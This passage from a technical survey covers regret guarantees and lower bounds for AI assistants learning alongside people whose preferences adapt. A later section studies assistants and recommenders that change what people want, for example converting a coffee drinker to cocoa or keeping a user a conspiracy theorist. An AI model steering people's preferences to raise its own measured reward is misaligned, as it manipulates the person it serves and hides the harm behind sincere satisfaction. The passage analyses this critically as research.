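Liu and colleagues illustrate the difference with a prisoner's dilemma in which both players start by cooperating and then copy each other's last move. Each earns 0.6 per round. Always defecting against the same partner moves would have earned 1 per round, so each player has an external regret of 4,000 over 10,000 rounds. But the partner would have retaliated, so the most either player could have gained is 0.4 in total, by defecting in the last round.

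The comparator set $\mathcal{C}_T$ can include only strategies whose total change in action probabilities, $P_T$, grows more slowly than $T$. Liu and colleagues prove that regret can otherwise grow in proportion to $T$, and that the memories of both the comparator and the person must also be limited. The three algorithms they analyse under these conditions all require the assistant to know the reward and to observe the person's whole strategy after each round, including how the person would have reacted to events that never happened.

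**The oracle algorithm** restarts regularly. In each round, it plays the strategy that would have done best since the last restart, with random noise added. Finding this strategy is a hard optimisation problem because each strategy affects later histories, so the algorithm requires an oracle that can solve it. If the oracle is accurate, regret is of order $T^{0.8}P_T^{0.2}$, plus a small loss per round from ignoring distant history. For $T = 10{,}000$ and $P_T = 1$, the first term is about 1,600.

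**The one-round algorithm** uses a weaker measure of regret, which is how much the total reward would have improved if the assistant had changed its strategy in a single round and otherwise played as before. This objective is linear, so the assistant can use gradient descent. But the algorithm can miss improvements that require several rounds of different behaviour, such as winning back a partner who forgives only after two friendly moves in a row. Regret per round, in this weaker sense, is of order $|\mathcal{A}|^{m+1}\sqrt{P_T/T}$ plus an error from considering only the last $m$ rounds, where $|\mathcal{A}|$ is the number of joint actions.

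**The frequency algorithm** treats the last few rounds as a state. It chooses how often each combination of history and joint action should occur in the long run, rather than choosing a strategy directly. Expected reward is linear in these frequencies, but they also depend on the person's strategy, which the assistant sees only after it has chosen. The algorithm therefore also relies on the person's strategy changing slowly. If $\Delta_T$ is the total change in the strategies of the person and the comparator, regret per round falls below $\varepsilon$ once $T$ is of order $\Delta_T/\varepsilon^4$. With $\Delta_T = 1$ and a constant of 1, this is 10,000 rounds for $\varepsilon = 0.1$.

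The guarantees for the oracle and one-round algorithms apply only to people who hardly react to past events. In a two-player game, they require the effect of those events to decay at a rate $\gamma$ of at most 1/8, which also limits the effect of the most recent round. A person who makes tea half the time after one history must make it between 44% and 56% of the time after any other, which rules out anyone who copies what the assistant did yesterday. The frequency algorithm allows much stronger reactions. It requires only that the person has limited memory and takes every action with at least some small probability, so it covers a person who copies the assistant 95% of the time.

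### The Stag Hunt experiment

In Stag Hunt, two players get 1 each if both hunt the stag and 0.5 each if both hunt hares. A player who hunts the stag alone gets 0.1, while the other gets 0.8 from hares. Both outcomes in which the players make the same choice are equilibria, but hunting the stag has the higher expected payoff only if the other player hunts it with probability above 2/3.

Liu and colleagues had two copies of the one-round algorithm play each other for 100,000 iterations, in 10,000 runs with random starting strategies. The players remembered one, two or three previous rounds. Liu and colleagues report that this method led to the better equilibrium more often. For comparison, two simple gradient learners with no memory and random starting probabilities of hunting the stag reach the better equilibrium only if those probabilities add up to more than 4/3, which happens in about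 22% of cases.

The experiment suggests that players can cooperate better if they take each other's reactions into account. But both players used the same algorithm, which is a much easier case than an assistant learning alongside a person.

### What each result assumes about people

| Result | Reward hidden from the assistant? | What the assistant observes | What the person must do | Guarantee |
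|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow change (Radanovic and colleagues) | No | The person's whole policy after each episode | Change by at most order $T^{-\alpha}$ between episodes | Regret of order $T^{\max\{1-3\alpha/7,\,1/4\}}$ against the best fixed policy |
| Scheduled trials (Chan and colleagues) | Yes | Requests | Ask most often for the option with the best average so far | Regret per round tends to zero |
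| Win-stay-lose-shift (Chan and colleagues) | Yes | Requests | Repeat a request after a good result and change it after a bad one | Same regret as the best learner that sees rewards |
| Imitate-then-commit (Loftin and colleagues) | Yes, except in recordings | The partner's actions, and recordings of other pairs | Have low external regret with anyone, and cooperate well within their community | Altruistic regret per round of at most $2\delta + 3\varepsilon + \delta_K$ |
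| Frequency algorithm (Liu and colleagues) | No | The person's whole strategy after each round | Have limited memory, act with some randomness, and change strategy slowly | Repeated policy regret per round below $\varepsilon$ after about $\Delta_T/\varepsilon^4$ rounds |

The same behaviour can satisfy one set of assumptions and violate another. A person who copies the assistant's last job changes policy completely whenever the assistant switches jobs, which violates the slow-change condition of Radanovic and colleagues. In Liu and colleagues' framework, this person follows one fixed strategy, and the theorem applies if that strategy includes a little randomness. A person who slowly loses interest in making toast, without reacting to the assistant at all, satisfies both sets of assumptions.

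The guarantees that don't require the assistant to know the reward depend more on how the person learns. Consistency is the weakest requirement, since many learning rules satisfy it, but Loftin and colleagues also assume access to recordings of other people whose preferences are known. Chan and colleagues don't, but an assistant that misunderstands how the person learns can do more harm than good. None of the four papers proves a guarantee for a person who adapts to the assistant while their hidden preference also drifts.

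## Proofs of what no learner can guarantee

All the guarantees for assistance games depend on restrictions, such as preferences unaffected by the players' actions, a comparator scaled down to 63% of its reward, or a partner who adapts only in certain ways. Lower-bound proofs show what can go wrong without these restrictions. Each constructs a game or a person for which every learner, or every fast one, keeps losing a large part of the reward however long it plays. The construction also shows which assumption causes the loss, and so what would have to change to avoid it.

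### Preferences that respond to the players

In the drinks game with three drinks and two signals, adaptive preferences can force a regret of $T/6$. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove this by looking at how the assistant is about to act on a given morning. Suppose it will choose its drink with these probabilities:

| | Tea | Coffee | Water |
|---|---|---|---|
| After one ring | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
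| After two rings | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.3 |

Each row adds up to 1, so at most one drink per row can have a probability above 1/2. With two rows and three drinks, at least one drink never has a probability above 1/2. Here that drink is water. A person who wants water has at most a 0.3 chance of getting it, whatever code they use.

The same argument works for $N$ preferences and $N-1$ signals. If the assistant is likely to satisfy each of $N-1$ preferences after some signal, those signals must all be different, so none is left for the last preference. If the person always wants the drink that has no signal, the pair therefore averages at most 1/2 per round.

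The comparator does better. Over $T$ rounds, the rarest of the $N$ preferences occurs at most $T/N$ times. A fixed pair that gives each of the others its own signal is right in all the remaining rounds, so the regret is at least

$$\frac{N-1}{N}\,T - \frac{T}{2} = \frac{N-2}{2N}\,T.$$

For $N = 3$, this bound is $T/6$. If there are fewer signals, the person can keep to $M_H + 1$ of the preferences, where $M_H$ is the number of signals, and the bound becomes $\frac{M_H-1}{2M_H+2}\,T$. With 20 drinks and five signals, the pair loses at least a third of the rounds, even if both players know which six drinks the person will ever want.

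With only one signal, the bound is zero. The players have nothing to coordinate, and multiplicative weights has low external regret even when preferences are adaptive. The bound doesn't apply when there are as many signals as drinks, because the players can use a fixed code that covers every drink. The loss arises when the players have to coordinate but have too few signals to distinguish every drink.

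The proof also assumes that the two players randomize independently, given their shared history. If they instead secretly drew a drink together each morning to leave out, and both used a code for the other two, every drink would have a 2/3 chance of success, and no preference could limit that chance to 1/2. More generally, if the assistant found out each past preference, both players could run multiplicative weights over the nine readings with the same random numbers. Their regret would be at most about 105 over 10,000 mornings, even with adaptive preferences, as long as those preferences couldn't depend on random numbers the players hadn't used yet.

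Ananthakrishnan and colleagues avoid the problem by assuming oblivious preferences, for which their algorithms achieve sublinear regret against the scaled-down comparator. They compare their negative result to a known result for learners that are penalized for switching actions, which also incur linear regret against an adaptive adversary.

A regret of $T/6$ doesn't mean that the pair should have used a fixed code and reading. If the assistant always served tea after one ring and coffee after two, the contrary person in the proof would want water every morning, and the pair would earn nothing. Suppose the assistant instead serves water half the time after either signal, and otherwise serves tea after one ring and coffee after two. Every drink then has a 1/2 chance of success, so the pair earns about 5,000 over 10,000 mornings. Its regret is still at least 1,667, because assistance regret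 scores the comparator on the preferences that actually arose. Policy regret would account for the different preferences that another pair would have faced.

### Finding the best reading

The limit of $1-1/e$, or about 63%, arises instead because finding the best reading can take too much computation. It applies even if preferences are oblivious and a single planner controls both players.

Suppose an assistant orders dinner from one of three restaurants, and the person has two signals. The person is equally likely to want each of six dishes, and an order earns 1 if the restaurant serves the dish they want:

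- **Restaurant A** serves pizza, pasta, salad and soup.
- **Restaurant B** serves pizza, pasta and curry.
- **Restaurant C** serves salad, soup and sushi.

A reading assigns a restaurant to each signal. Restaurants B and C together cover all six dishes. The obvious approach of starting with A, which serves the most dishes, and then adding B or C covers only five.

It is easy to find the best reading for a given code, or the best code for a given reading. But if each player only improves their own half, they can get stuck before reaching the best solution. Suppose one ring means A and two rings mean B, and the person rings twice only for curry. The assistant can't improve by changing restaurants, because only B serves curry, and A serves four of the five dishes for which the person rings once, more than B or C. The person can't improve by changing the code, because the only dish they don't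 get is sushi, which neither A nor B serves. In the best solution, the person also rings twice for pizza and pasta, and the assistant orders from C after one ring. Neither change improves the result without the other.

Choosing restaurants in this way is an example of the maximum coverage problem, where the task is to choose $k$ sets from a collection so that together they contain as many elements as possible. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues turn any such problem into an assistance game. Each element becomes a preference, each set becomes an assistant action, and the person has $k$ signals. The reward is 1 if the chosen set contains the element that the person wants. When all elements are equally likely, the success rate of the best pair of policies equals the largest fraction of elements that $k$ sets can cover.

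Feige proved in 1998 that this problem is hard even to approximate. For any small $\delta > 0$, it is NP-hard to distinguish collections in which some $k$ sets cover everything from collections in which no $k$ sets cover more than a fraction $1-1/e+\delta$. A fast method for doing so would give fast methods for a huge class of problems that computer scientists believe have none.

A learner with a better guarantee would provide such a method. Suppose a fast algorithm had low regret against 75% of the comparator's reward. One could then use it as follows:

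1. Let it play the game with preferences drawn at random, for long enough that its average regret is at most 0.029.
2. Record the code and reading that it uses in each round, and calculate their success rate over all elements.
3. Answer "yes, $k$ sets cover everything" if any of these success rates is at least 0.706.

If $k$ sets cover everything, the comparator earns 1 in every round, so the algorithm's policies have an expected success rate of at least $0.75 - 0.029 = 0.721$. (The algorithm picks each pair of policies before it receives that round's preference, so it can't benefit from luck in the draw.) In the other case, with $\delta = 0.059$, no pair can exceed 0.691, so a "yes" is always correct.

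The procedure can miss a "yes" because 0.721 is only an average. But the proof shows that each attempt has at least a 5% chance of finding it, so the chance that 100 attempts all miss it is below 1%. The same argument works for any factor above $1-1/e$. Guaranteeing such a factor would imply that RP = NP, where RP is the class of problems that fast randomised methods can solve without ever wrongly answering "yes". Most computer scientists think the two classes differ.

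The theorem only rules out algorithms that are fast and also have a regret bound that grows moderately with the size of the game. With few enough signals, an algorithm can still list every reading and get a guarantee against the comparator's full reward. With 20 restaurants, there are 400 readings for two signals and about $10^{13}$ for ten. For any fixed number of signals, the number of readings grows only polynomially with the number of assistant actions, so the hardness comes from letting the number of signals grow.

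Many games with a large number of signals are also easy. In the drinks game, each drink satisfies exactly one preference, so the best reading serves the most common preferences, which can be found by counting. The hard cases involve assistant actions that satisfy overlapping sets of preferences, as the restaurants do.

Better communication about the plan wouldn't help either, because the game in the proof is hard even for a planner who controls both players and knows exactly how often each preference occurs. A shared codebook lets the person tell the assistant which reading to use, but someone still has to find a good reading.

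### Partners who never forgive

An assistant can also fail when it knows the reward and there is no hidden preference, simply because it doesn't know how its partner will react. Loftin and Oliehoek give an example with the following rewards. In household terms, dinner requires one player to cook and the other to clean, or the person can do everything alone:

| | Person cleans | Person cooks | Person does everything |
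|---|---|---|---|
| **Assistant cooks** | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| **Assistant cleans** | 0 | 2 | 1 |

One type of person expects the assistant to cook. They clean as long as it cooks, but if it ever cleans instead, they do everything themselves from then on. Game theorists call this a grim-trigger strategy. A second type expects the assistant to clean and reacts the same way if it cooks.

With each type, a different fixed strategy earns 2 per day forever. But whatever the assistant does on the first day permanently alienates one of the two types. Suppose it cooks with probability $p$ and then sticks with its choice. Its long-run average is $2p + (1-p) = 1+p$ with the first type and $2-p$ with the second. Compared with the best fixed strategy, it loses $1-p$ with the first type and $p$ with the second. At least one of these losses is 1/2 or more, so even the best choice, $p = 1/2$, has a worst-case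 policy regret of 1/2 per day.

Few people are this unforgiving, but Loftin and Oliehoek point out that someone might reasonably retreat to a safe routine if a partner doesn't behave as expected at first. The assistant then has the same problem, because it can't try both jobs without consequences.

### Partners who forgive, but slowly

The obvious remedy is to assume that the partner eventually forgives mistakes. Two versions of this assumption lead to very different results.

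A partner is flexible if the assistant can evaluate any of its candidate strategies in a trial of limited length, whatever has happened before. Let $r_n$ be the reward on day $n$. For each candidate strategy $e$, there must be a long-run value $\mu_e$ such that, if the assistant follows $e$ for $s$ days after any history $h$, then

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\,\left|\frac1s\sum_{n=|h|+1}^{|h|+s} r_n - \mu_e\right|\,\right] \le c\,s^{-r}.$$

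Here $|h|$ is the length of the history, and $c$ and $r > 1/4$ are constants that don't depend on it. With $c = 1$ and $r = 1/2$, for example, the average over a 100-day trial is off by at most 0.1 in expectation. The strategic experts algorithm tries out strategies in this way and has no long-run policy regret against flexible partners.

However, some ordinary ways of learning aren't flexible. In fictitious play, a person assumes that the assistant will choose each action as often as it has in the past, and picks the best response to those frequencies. Suppose the assistant has cooked for 1,000 days and then starts to clean. It has still cooked on most days, so the person keeps cleaning too, and nobody cooks for about another 1,000 days. Then the person switches to cooking, and the pair earns 2 per day from then on. A 500-day trial of cleaning would have given an average reward of 0, even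 though the strategy's long-run value is 2.

After 10,000 days of cooking, the same change would take another 10,000 days. No fixed trial length is enough, because the person's inertia grows with the length of the history. Multiplicative weights has the same problem after a long stable period. Another algorithm, follow or explore, allows the necessary trial length to grow, but only if it grows more slowly than the fourth root of the number of days so far, which is 10 at 10,000 days.

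A person using fictitious play always adapts eventually if the assistant commits to a strategy. Loftin and Oliehoek call a partner open-ended if committing to a strategy forever earns the assistant the same long-run average reward after any history. Every flexible partner is open-ended, and so is a person using fictitious play when both players share a reward and have finitely many actions, but a grim-trigger partner is not.

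### Why slow forgiveness isn't enough

The main theorem of Loftin and Oliehoek is that no algorithm can learn to cooperate with every open-ended partner. Take a game in which each player chooses one of $N \ge 3$ actions, and both earn 1 if the choices match and 0 otherwise. For every learning algorithm, there is an open-ended partner against whom its long-run policy regret per round is at least

$$\frac12\left(\frac{N-2}{N}-\delta\right)^2,$$

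where $\delta$ can be as small as one likes.

Suppose the assistant leaves the car keys in one of ten places each morning, and the person looks in one place before giving up. The proof covers two kinds of assistant.

**An assistant that eventually settles on one place.** The proof picks the place this assistant is least likely to settle on, say the fruit bowl. The probability that it settles there is at most 1/10. The person looks in random places until the assistant has almost certainly settled. After that, they look in the fruit bowl if the keys were there the previous morning, and at random otherwise. An assistant that always used the fruit bowl would therefore succeed almost every time in the long run. This assistant usually settles somewhere else, where it succeeds one morning in ten and never learns that the fruit bowl would work better. Its regret is at least 0.8 per morning, minus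 $\delta$.

**An assistant that never stops trying new places.** Each time the assistant moves the keys, the person works out from its algorithm how long it is likely to leave them there. The person looks at random until that time has almost certainly passed, and would then start looking in the new place. Keeping the keys in any one place would therefore earn 1 per morning in the long run, but the assistant keeps moving them too soon and succeeds only one morning in ten. The person allows a smaller chance of error after each successive move, which keeps the total chance that the assistant ever leaves the keys long enough below $\delta$. The assistant's regret is therefore at least $0.9 - \delta$ per morning.

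An algorithm can also choose at random whether it ever settles. Let $\gamma$ be the probability that it never does when the person looks at random. Ignoring $\delta$, the first construction forces a regret of at least $0.8-\gamma$, and the second at least $0.8\gamma$. The larger of these bounds is smallest at $\gamma = 4/9$, where both are about 0.36. The theorem's formula is a simpler but slightly weaker bound, which gives 0.32 for ten places.

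The regret measure may be too harsh on early mistakes, so Loftin and Oliehoek define open-ended regret, which compares the assistant with what a fixed strategy could still guarantee after the worst possible start. This solves the grim-trigger problem, because with either type of person, every fixed strategy earns 1 per day after the worst start, and the assistant earns at least that much. But it doesn't change the main theorem, because with an open-ended partner, each strategy has the same long-run value after any start.

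The proof first fixes the assistant's algorithm, then constructs a person with enough patience to defeat it. Real people don't calculate how long an assistant will persist and then wait slightly longer. The theorem therefore shows that assuming people are willing to forgive isn't enough for a guarantee, but not that any particular algorithm fails with ordinary people.

The proof also has a technical gap, because if the algorithm may or may not settle, the person's prediction can require a calculation that never finishes. No computer could then play the person's part. Loftin and Oliehoek leave open whether some computable algorithm succeeds with every computable open-ended partner. The existing algorithms they discuss, including strategic experts and follow or explore, still fail, because they never stop exploring and a computer can carry out the strategy that defeats such algorithms.

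### Partners who adapt for a reason

Loftin and Oliehoek suggest assuming that a partner reacts rationally, given what the partner believes about the assistant. They outline two ways to make this assumption precise.

In the first, the person chooses the simplest strategy among those that do best given their beliefs, where the simplest is the one that the smallest program could carry out. If the person in the dinner game is certain that the assistant will always cook, they would never adopt the grim-trigger strategy, because always cleaning does just as well and is simpler. If they think the assistant is equally likely to always cook or always clean, it is worth adapting to what it does, even though this takes a more complex strategy.

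The second approach limits how deeply the person reasons. Level-0 strategies don't react to the partner. A level-1 person responds as well as possible to a level-0 partner, and a level-2 person takes into account partners at both lower levels. The partner in the second half of the proof has to anticipate how an adaptive assistant will explore. Capping the level might rule out such a partner but still allow a person who learns from the assistant's behaviour.

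Loftin and Oliehoek leave algorithms and regret bounds for both ideas to future work. Loftin's later work on altruistic regret instead assumes that the partner belongs to a community whose members already cooperate well.

These assumptions also depend on the person's beliefs, which an assistant can't observe. In the dinner game, someone who expects the assistant to cook and someone who expects it to clean can both be rational. An assistant that starts with the wrong job may still waste some time, but it no longer risks permanent, pointless retaliation.

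### Experts who repair every mistake

Zhao and colleagues show that a person who knows exactly what they want and always responds perfectly can make learning much harder for an assistant. In their Stackelberg game, the assistant moves first, and the person, who knows the true reward, gives the best response for that round. Depending on the form of the reward, such a person can change the number of rounds the assistant needs from a constant to one that grows exponentially, even when the reward is linear in the unknown preference.

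A person who repairs every mistake also hides how serious each one was. Suppose an assistant prepares a breakfast tray with 20 yes-or-no choices, such as whether to toast the bread and whether to add milk. If the person keeps the tray, the reward is the fraction of choices that match their preference. They can instead clear it away and make their own breakfast, which is worth 0.9 after allowing for the effort. They do this unless at least 19 choices are right.

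If the person always kept the tray, the assistant could learn their preference within 21 mornings by changing one choice at a time and seeing whether the reward rose or fell. But an expert replaces almost every tray, and the reward is then 0.9 whether the assistant got 2 choices right or 18.

There are $2^{20}$, or about a million, possible preferences. The person would keep a given tray under only 21 of them: the one it matches exactly, and the 20 that differ from it in one choice. A replaced tray therefore rules out only 21 preferences. If all preferences are equally likely, the chance that the person keeps even one tray in 10,000 mornings is at most 20%, whatever algorithm the assistant uses. On average, the person first keeps a tray after at least 25,000 mornings, or 68 years.

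Until then, the person gets what they would have had without an assistant. The regret is only 0.1 per morning, because their own breakfast is nearly as good as a perfect tray. A less capable person would be easier to learn from. If their own breakfast were worth 0.5, they would keep about 41% of randomly chosen trays, and the assistant would quickly learn the right choices from the rewards of those trays.

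A similar argument shows how regret grows with $T$ when the choices are continuous. Describe both the assistant's action and the preference by a direction in $d$ dimensions, so that the reward is 1 when they coincide and falls as the angle between them grows. Suppose the person's own effort is worth $1-\Delta$. If the reward is the cosine of the angle, the person accepts the assistant's work only if the angle is less than about $\sqrt{2\Delta}$. The directions this close to the preference make up a fraction of order $\Delta^{(d-1)/2}$ of the total, so the assistant needs on the order of $\Delta^{-(d-1)/2}$ attempts to find one. If $\Delta$ is about $T^{-2/(d-1)}$, this takes the whole game, with a loss of $\Delta$ in each round. The total regret is then of order

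$$T\,\Delta = T^{(d-3)/(d-1)}.$$

In five dimensions, this is $\sqrt T$. In 20 dimensions, the exponent is about 0.89, and as the number of dimensions grows, the rate approaches $T$. The constants also depend on $d$, so the exponent alone doesn't give the loss at a particular horizon.

An expert can also make learning faster. If the person corrects the tray instead of clearing it away, and the assistant sees the result, it learns all 20 choices in one morning. For games in which the human's action is informative, Zhao and colleagues obtain regret of order $\log^2 T$ or $\sqrt T$. Ignoring constants, these are about 85 and 100 for 10,000 rounds, and about 190 and 1,000 for a million.

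The deciding factor is therefore whether the person's response contains information about their preference. An expert who considers only today's breakfast will clear the tray away whenever that is quicker than correcting it. An expert who expects the assistant to serve breakfast for years has reason to spend a few extra minutes on a correction once, or to leave a bad tray as it is so that the assistant learns how bad it was.

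## When the assistant itself changes the preference

An assistant that can't serve a preference well can sometimes change it instead. Suppose a person likes filter coffee, and the best coffee the assistant can make is worth 0.6 to them. For the first 10 of 100 mornings, the assistant serves this coffee and praises cocoa. The person then comes to prefer cocoa, which the assistant makes perfectly, so each of the remaining 90 mornings is worth 1.0.

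The assistant always served the best drink by each morning's preference, so its dynamic regret is zero. But by the original preference, a cup of cocoa is worth only 0.2, which is 0.4 less than the coffee, so the total loss over 90 cups is 36.

If the person, once converted, values the coffee at 0.3, the totals are:

| Assistant | By the original preference | By each morning's preference | By the final preference |
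|---|---|---|---|
| Serves coffee and never mentions cocoa | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Talks the person into cocoa | 24 | 96 | 93 |

Policy regret, which accounts for how the person would have reacted to a different strategy, solves only part of the problem. Suppose the comparator can be any strategy, including "praise cocoa for ten mornings, then serve it". If each morning's preference determines the reward, the assistant that never mentions cocoa has a policy regret of 36, because it failed to change the person's mind. If the original preference determines the reward, the assistant that praises cocoa has the regret of 36. The definition specifies which histories to compare, but someone still has to decide whether to judge them by the person's earlier preference for coffee or later preference for cocoa.

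### Learning when actions have lasting effects

*Influential Bandits* (Sato and Ito, 2025) studies a learner whose choices change how much a person will enjoy each option later. For example, a horror film makes the next one less appealing, while a comedy in between may restore interest. In the model, each choice adds a fixed but unknown amount to the loss from every option. The comparator replays the game from the start, as in policy regret, but it can use any sequence of choices.

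Suppose each coffee adds 1 to the loss from every later coffee and 1/2 to the loss from every later tea, while each tea adds 1/2 and 1/4 respectively. With suitable starting losses, it is best to serve tea every time. If the assistant serves coffee on the first morning, the loss from every later tea is 1/4 higher than if it had served tea, which adds up to about 2,500 over 10,000 mornings. No learner can be sure of avoiding this extra loss, because its first choice is a guess. But linear regret is a good result here, because losses keep growing in this model and even the best sequence loses about 12.5 million.

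A standard bandit algorithm can have regret of order $T^2/\log^2 T$ because it relies on old estimates for options it hasn't tried recently, although its other choices may have made those options worse. Sato and Ito's algorithm treats old estimates as out of date, so it keeps retrying every option. If no choice changes any loss by more than 1, its regret is of order $KT\log T$ for $K$ options.

Other models assume that past actions affect the rewards of related future actions. Some algorithms for these models commit to a block of actions before updating their estimates, and have regret of order $T^{3/4}$. *Generalized Linear Bandits with Memory* (2026) argues that this rate comes from loose control of uncertainty within the blocks, not from the problem itself.

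### Recommendations that shape taste

Agarwal and Brown (2022), in *Diversified Recommendations for Agents with Adaptive Preferences*, study a platform that offers a person $k$ out of $n$ items in each round. The person's memory $v$ records what share of their past choices each item makes up. They choose item $i$ from the menu $K$ with probability

$$\frac{f_i(v)}{\sum_{j \in K} f_j(v)},$$

where $f_i(v)$ is the item's current score. The platform then receives a reward for that item, such as advertising revenue. This reward need not reflect how much the person likes the item.

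Suppose the platform offers two of three drinks each day. After a long run of tea, tea has a score of 0.9, and coffee and water have 0.3 each. The person then picks coffee a quarter of the time when the alternative is tea, and half the time when it is water. The platform can't get them to choose coffee half the time and tea a quarter of the time, even if every menu includes coffee. After a long run of coffee, the scores of tea and coffee are swapped, and the platform can achieve that split. In both cases, it can get the person to choose each drink a third of the time.

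Agarwal and Brown compare the platform with the best fixed mix of items that it could achieve immediately from any memory. They call these mixes the everywhere instantaneously realizable distributions, or EIRD. They prove that a comparator that can use any mix available to someone with a balanced memory is too strong. In their construction, choosing one item makes another less appealing, as if biscuits put people off fruit. Suppose the platform earns 1/6 for each biscuit in the first half of the game and 1 for each piece of fruit in the second half. The comparator gets half biscuits and half fruit throughout, as if the early biscuits had no effect on people's taste for fruit. A real platform has to give up some biscuits early or some fruit later. With these rewards, their argument gives a regret of at least about 350 over 10,000 rounds, even if the platform knows exactly how tastes change.

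The platform can achieve regret of order $T^{3/4}$, up to logarithmic factors, against the EIRD comparator under two conditions. First, every item must always have a score of at least $k^2/n$, where $k$ is the menu size and $n$ is the number of items. With menus of two and a minimum score of 0.3, the platform therefore needs at least 14 items. Second, the platform must be able to work out the person's behaviour at every memory from their behaviour near one memory.

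Agarwal and Brown (2023), in *Online Recommendations for Agents with Discounted Adaptive Preferences*, replace the second condition with the weaker requirement that scores change smoothly with memory. They also lower the minimum score to $k/n$ and let old choices fade from memory.

They prove a second guarantee for people whose liking for an item roughly increases with how often they have chosen it recently. The comparator can then be almost any mix, including one in which the person nearly always picks the most profitable item. To compete with it, the algorithm gradually moves the person's memory towards the mix it wants. For $T = 10{,}000$, ignoring constants, logarithms and the number of items, the regret rates are:

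| Rounds that dominate memory | Against EIRD | Against almost any mix, if familiarity increases liking |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5,620 | 3,480 |
| 100 | 3,160 | 2,000 |
| 1,000 | 1,780 | 3,480 |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | Linear regret is unavoidable |

A long memory helps against EIRD because the person's tastes hardly change while the platform is learning them. The second guarantee works best with a memory of intermediate length, because the platform needs time to learn the person's tastes but must also be able to change them. The table leaves out large factors. With four items, the second bound includes a factor of at least 256 if scores can change as fast as memory does. Even at its best rate, the bound then falls below $T$ only after about 70 billion rounds.

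If memory covers only a fixed number of rounds, regret of order $T^{5/6}$ is possible when familiarity increases liking and the reward distribution rarely changes. If familiarity need not increase liking, regret can be linear for a number of rounds that grows faster than any power of $n$.

Brown, Papadimitriou and Roughgarden (2024) prove a more general result in *Online Stackelberg Optimization via Nonlinear Control*, where the person's taste or behaviour is a state that the learner controls. The learner picks a target state using an online optimisation method, then takes the action that moves the person there. If it knows how its actions affect the state, and can either hold the state still or move it slightly in any direction, its regret against the best fixed state is of order $\sqrt T$. If it can't keep the state near its current value, regret can be linear. In the coffee example, the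 best fixed state is a preference for cocoa, so an assistant with this guarantee would have to change the person's preference to cocoa.

These theorems bound how much the platform or assistant loses. The second guarantee in the table is stronger than the first because the platform has more influence over the person. Neither accounts for what the person originally wanted.

### Initial, current and final preferences

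Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives for an assistant that can change a person's preferences. They say an assistant influences someone if the person's preferences develop differently than they would have if the assistant had done nothing.

| Preference that scores each round | Main problem |
|---|---|
| Initial | Can lock in the first preference, and can still encourage influence |
| Current | Rewards changing the person to be easier to satisfy |
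| Final | Rewards influence even more, because earlier objections don't count |
| Those the person would have had without the assistant | Rules out helping people improve on those preferences, and can still encourage influence |
| Current, but the assistant may not influence preferences | Often leaves inaction as the only option |
| Current, looking only one round ahead | Makes the assistant less capable, and still allows clickbait |
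| One that the designer considers correct | Requires the designer to choose |
| All reachable preferences, each of which must rate the assistant at least as highly as inaction | Often leaves inaction as the only option |

In one example, Bob doesn't want to see conspiracy theories, but would want to see them if he became a conspiracy theorist. The first attempt to convert him scores −100 by his current preference, and each later one scores 100. An assistant that maximises current reward converts him if it plans more than two rounds ahead, while one that maximises final reward converts him even with a single round. An assistant that maximises initial reward doesn't try to convert him. But if Bob starts out as a conspiracy theorist, that assistant keeps him one, and converts him again if he ever changes his mind.

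Using the initial preference doesn't always prevent influence, either. In an example that Carroll and colleagues adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man wants above all to be a poet, but he would hate the life once he had it. His initial preference implies that the assistant should push him into poetry and keep him there, however unhappy he becomes.

Carroll and colleagues also prove that, in a class of simple models with two possible preferences, an assistant that maximises current reward over a long enough period will influence the person's preference if the new one has a higher long-run average reward. Suppose converting the coffee drinker meant ten mornings with no reward, a total loss of 6. Each later morning gains 0.4, so 15 cups of cocoa make up the loss. A shorter planning horizon would remove this incentive, but the assistant would also fail to account for any harm that appears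 later.

The last objective in the table, which Carroll and colleagues call ParetoUD, allows influence that is better than inaction by every preference. It also requires that no other strategy that meets this condition is better by one preference and at least as good by all the others. How cautious this makes the assistant depends on what would happen without it. If the person would otherwise make themselves the same coffee, inaction is worth 60 by the original preference, and the assistant may not serve even one cocoa. If they would otherwise have no drink, inaction is worth 0. Talking them into cocoa then meets both conditions, although it still loses 36 compared with serving coffee.

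### Whose preference should count

The main argument for using current preferences is that the current person has to live with the result. Once the person prefers cocoa, serving the original preference means bringing them coffee they value at 0.3 instead of cocoa they value at 1.0. Over 90 mornings this would lose 63 by their own standard, and it wouldn't undo the persuasion. Carroll and colleagues also describe a therapy chatbot that uses a patient's initial preferences and therefore encourages unhealthy ways of thinking, even though the patient would have come to question them. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) similarly argues that holding people to their current values may prevent experiences that would have changed those values.

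A new preference may also be better informed. *How do you know you won't like it if you've (never) tried* (2026) models people who learn their tastes from what they consume, and shows that a provider can help or stop this learning. Suppose someone overestimates how much they like coffee by 0.2 and underestimates how much they like milk by the same amount. If the provider only ever serves them the two together, the errors cancel and the drink is always as good as they expected, so they never discover either mistake. Their preferences stay the same only because the provider has kept them from learning.

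The argument against using current preferences is that they give the assistant credit for changes it caused. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that we can't tell whether a system respects people's agency or shapes what they want by checking whether it satisfies the preferences they express. The cocoa drinker is sincerely satisfied, so asking them wouldn't reveal the problem.

This objection is weaker if the assistant uses current preferences only to decide which drink to serve today. It can bring cocoa to someone who now wants it without treating the change in their preference as an achievement. The difficulty comes from adding up current rewards to compare long-term strategies, which calculating regret requires.

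The mathematics can't show whether a change was legitimate. If the assistant had instead helped someone who drank mostly sugary drinks to enjoy plain tea, the numbers could be the same, but many people would welcome the change. Carroll and colleagues likewise find that they can make influence seem better or worse by changing the story but not the model.

A compromise is to give weight to past, present and future values, as the philosopher Richard Pettigrew proposes. In the coffee example, always serving coffee scores 60 by the original preference and 30 by the cocoa preference, while conversion scores 24 and 93. Conversion has the higher weighted score unless the original preference has more than about 64% of the weight. If a preference counts only when the person comes to have it, the threshold falls to about 48%, because someone who never converts has only the original preference, so always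 serving coffee scores 60 overall. A regret bound can hold for any choice of weights, so it gives no basis for choosing them.

*Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) suggests that the weight given to a later judgement should depend on how the preference changed. The judgement might deserve more weight if the person has thought the matter through, and less if they have stopped considering relevant information. To apply this rule, an assistant would need to know why the person changed their mind, which their choices and rewards may not reveal.

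## Simulations with preferences that change

In the three main simulations of drift, people only score or compare what a single learner offers, so these simulations test the guarantees for single learners more than those for pairs.

### People who reverse their ratings

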